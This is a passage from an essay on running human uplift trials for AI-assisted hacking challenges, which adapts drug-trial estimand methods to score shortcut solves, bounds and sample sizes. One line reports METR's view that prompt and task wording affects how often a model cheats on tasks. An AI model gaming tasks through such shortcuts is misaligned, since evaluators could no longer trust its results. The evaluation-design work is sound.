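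Experimenters can go too far in discounting shortcuts. They may treat every unintended solution as a shortcut, including ones that would work on a real target. They may also count every shortcut solve as a failure. A person who happened to find a leaked flag in the first ten minutes then gets the same score as one who tried for eight hours and failed, although the first person might have solved the challenge easily. If more people take shortcuts in the AI arm than in the control arm, scoring them as failures lowers the measured uplift.

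Both positions treat all unplanned solves alike, which the drug-trial guidance suggests is a mistake. According to *The estimands framework*, a primer on the guideline, researchers should choose a strategy for each type of event, and one study can use several. Counting results regardless of an event is suitable only if the event would also happen in routine care. For example, patients in routine care do take extra painkillers, so a trial of how a drug works there can count their results whether or not they took any.

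For a hacking trial, routine practice means attacking a real target, so researchers can use the realism test to sort unplanned solves. Solves that fail the test shouldn't count, and those that pass should, unless the trial measures one particular skill.

How experts sort unplanned solutions can change the result a good deal. Suppose the experts in the invented trial first called every unplanned solution a shortcut, then found that four of the 12 people in the AI arm got in through a default password that a real company could have left in place. There would then be 27 valid solves with AI and 18 without, and the uplift would be 9 points instead of 5. The bounds would also narrow, to between 7 and 17 points, because the researchers would be uncertain about only ten people.

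Even when every solve is classified correctly, we still don't know what those ten would otherwise have done. The number of valid solves is the best main result because anyone can check it against the records, but researchers should publish the bounds beside it. A government that wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous model will look at the upper bound, while one considering a costly restriction will also look at the lower bound.

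### What to decide before the trial

In drug trials, researchers have to identify the possible intercurrent events, and consider how to handle them, before the study starts, as *Current developments of the estimand concept* explains. A hacking trial needs the same decisions in writing before the first session:

- **The question.** The researchers state whether they want to know who captured a flag, who solved the challenge by a valid path, or who could have solved it if it had contained no shortcuts.
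- **The score for each class of solve.** Solves that the experts can't classify need a rule too. The simplest is to compute the result twice, once with all of them valid and once with none.
- **What happens after a shortcut.** If participants are going to get a repaired copy, the researchers need to have one ready, and the rules for offering it must be the same in both arms.
- **Instructions and prizes.** METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Paskov and colleagues note that strong incentives make a study more like real life but may also encourage the control group to cheat.

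One expert in those interviews recommended writing down in advance what different results would mean for the real world. That would help here, because people who have agreed that 5 points is reassuring and 15 is alarming will see at once that they can't determine from the invented trial which situation they are in.

Afterwards, the researchers should publish the uplift under each rule, the bounds, and the experts' counts for each arm. Readers who disagree with the main rule can then work out the result under their own. Every result needs a confidence interval, because labelling results only "significant" or "not significant" would make the findings under the first two rules seem to contradict each other, even though their intervals overlap widely.

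The choice of rule also affects how many people the trial needs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap in flags, a rise from 20 to 35 per cent, researchers need about 140 people in each arm. To have the same chance of detecting the gap in valid solves, a rise from 18 to 23 per cent, they need about 1,020. A team that plans its trial from flag counts in a pilot study, without checking how people captured the flags, could recruit only a seventh of the participants it needs.
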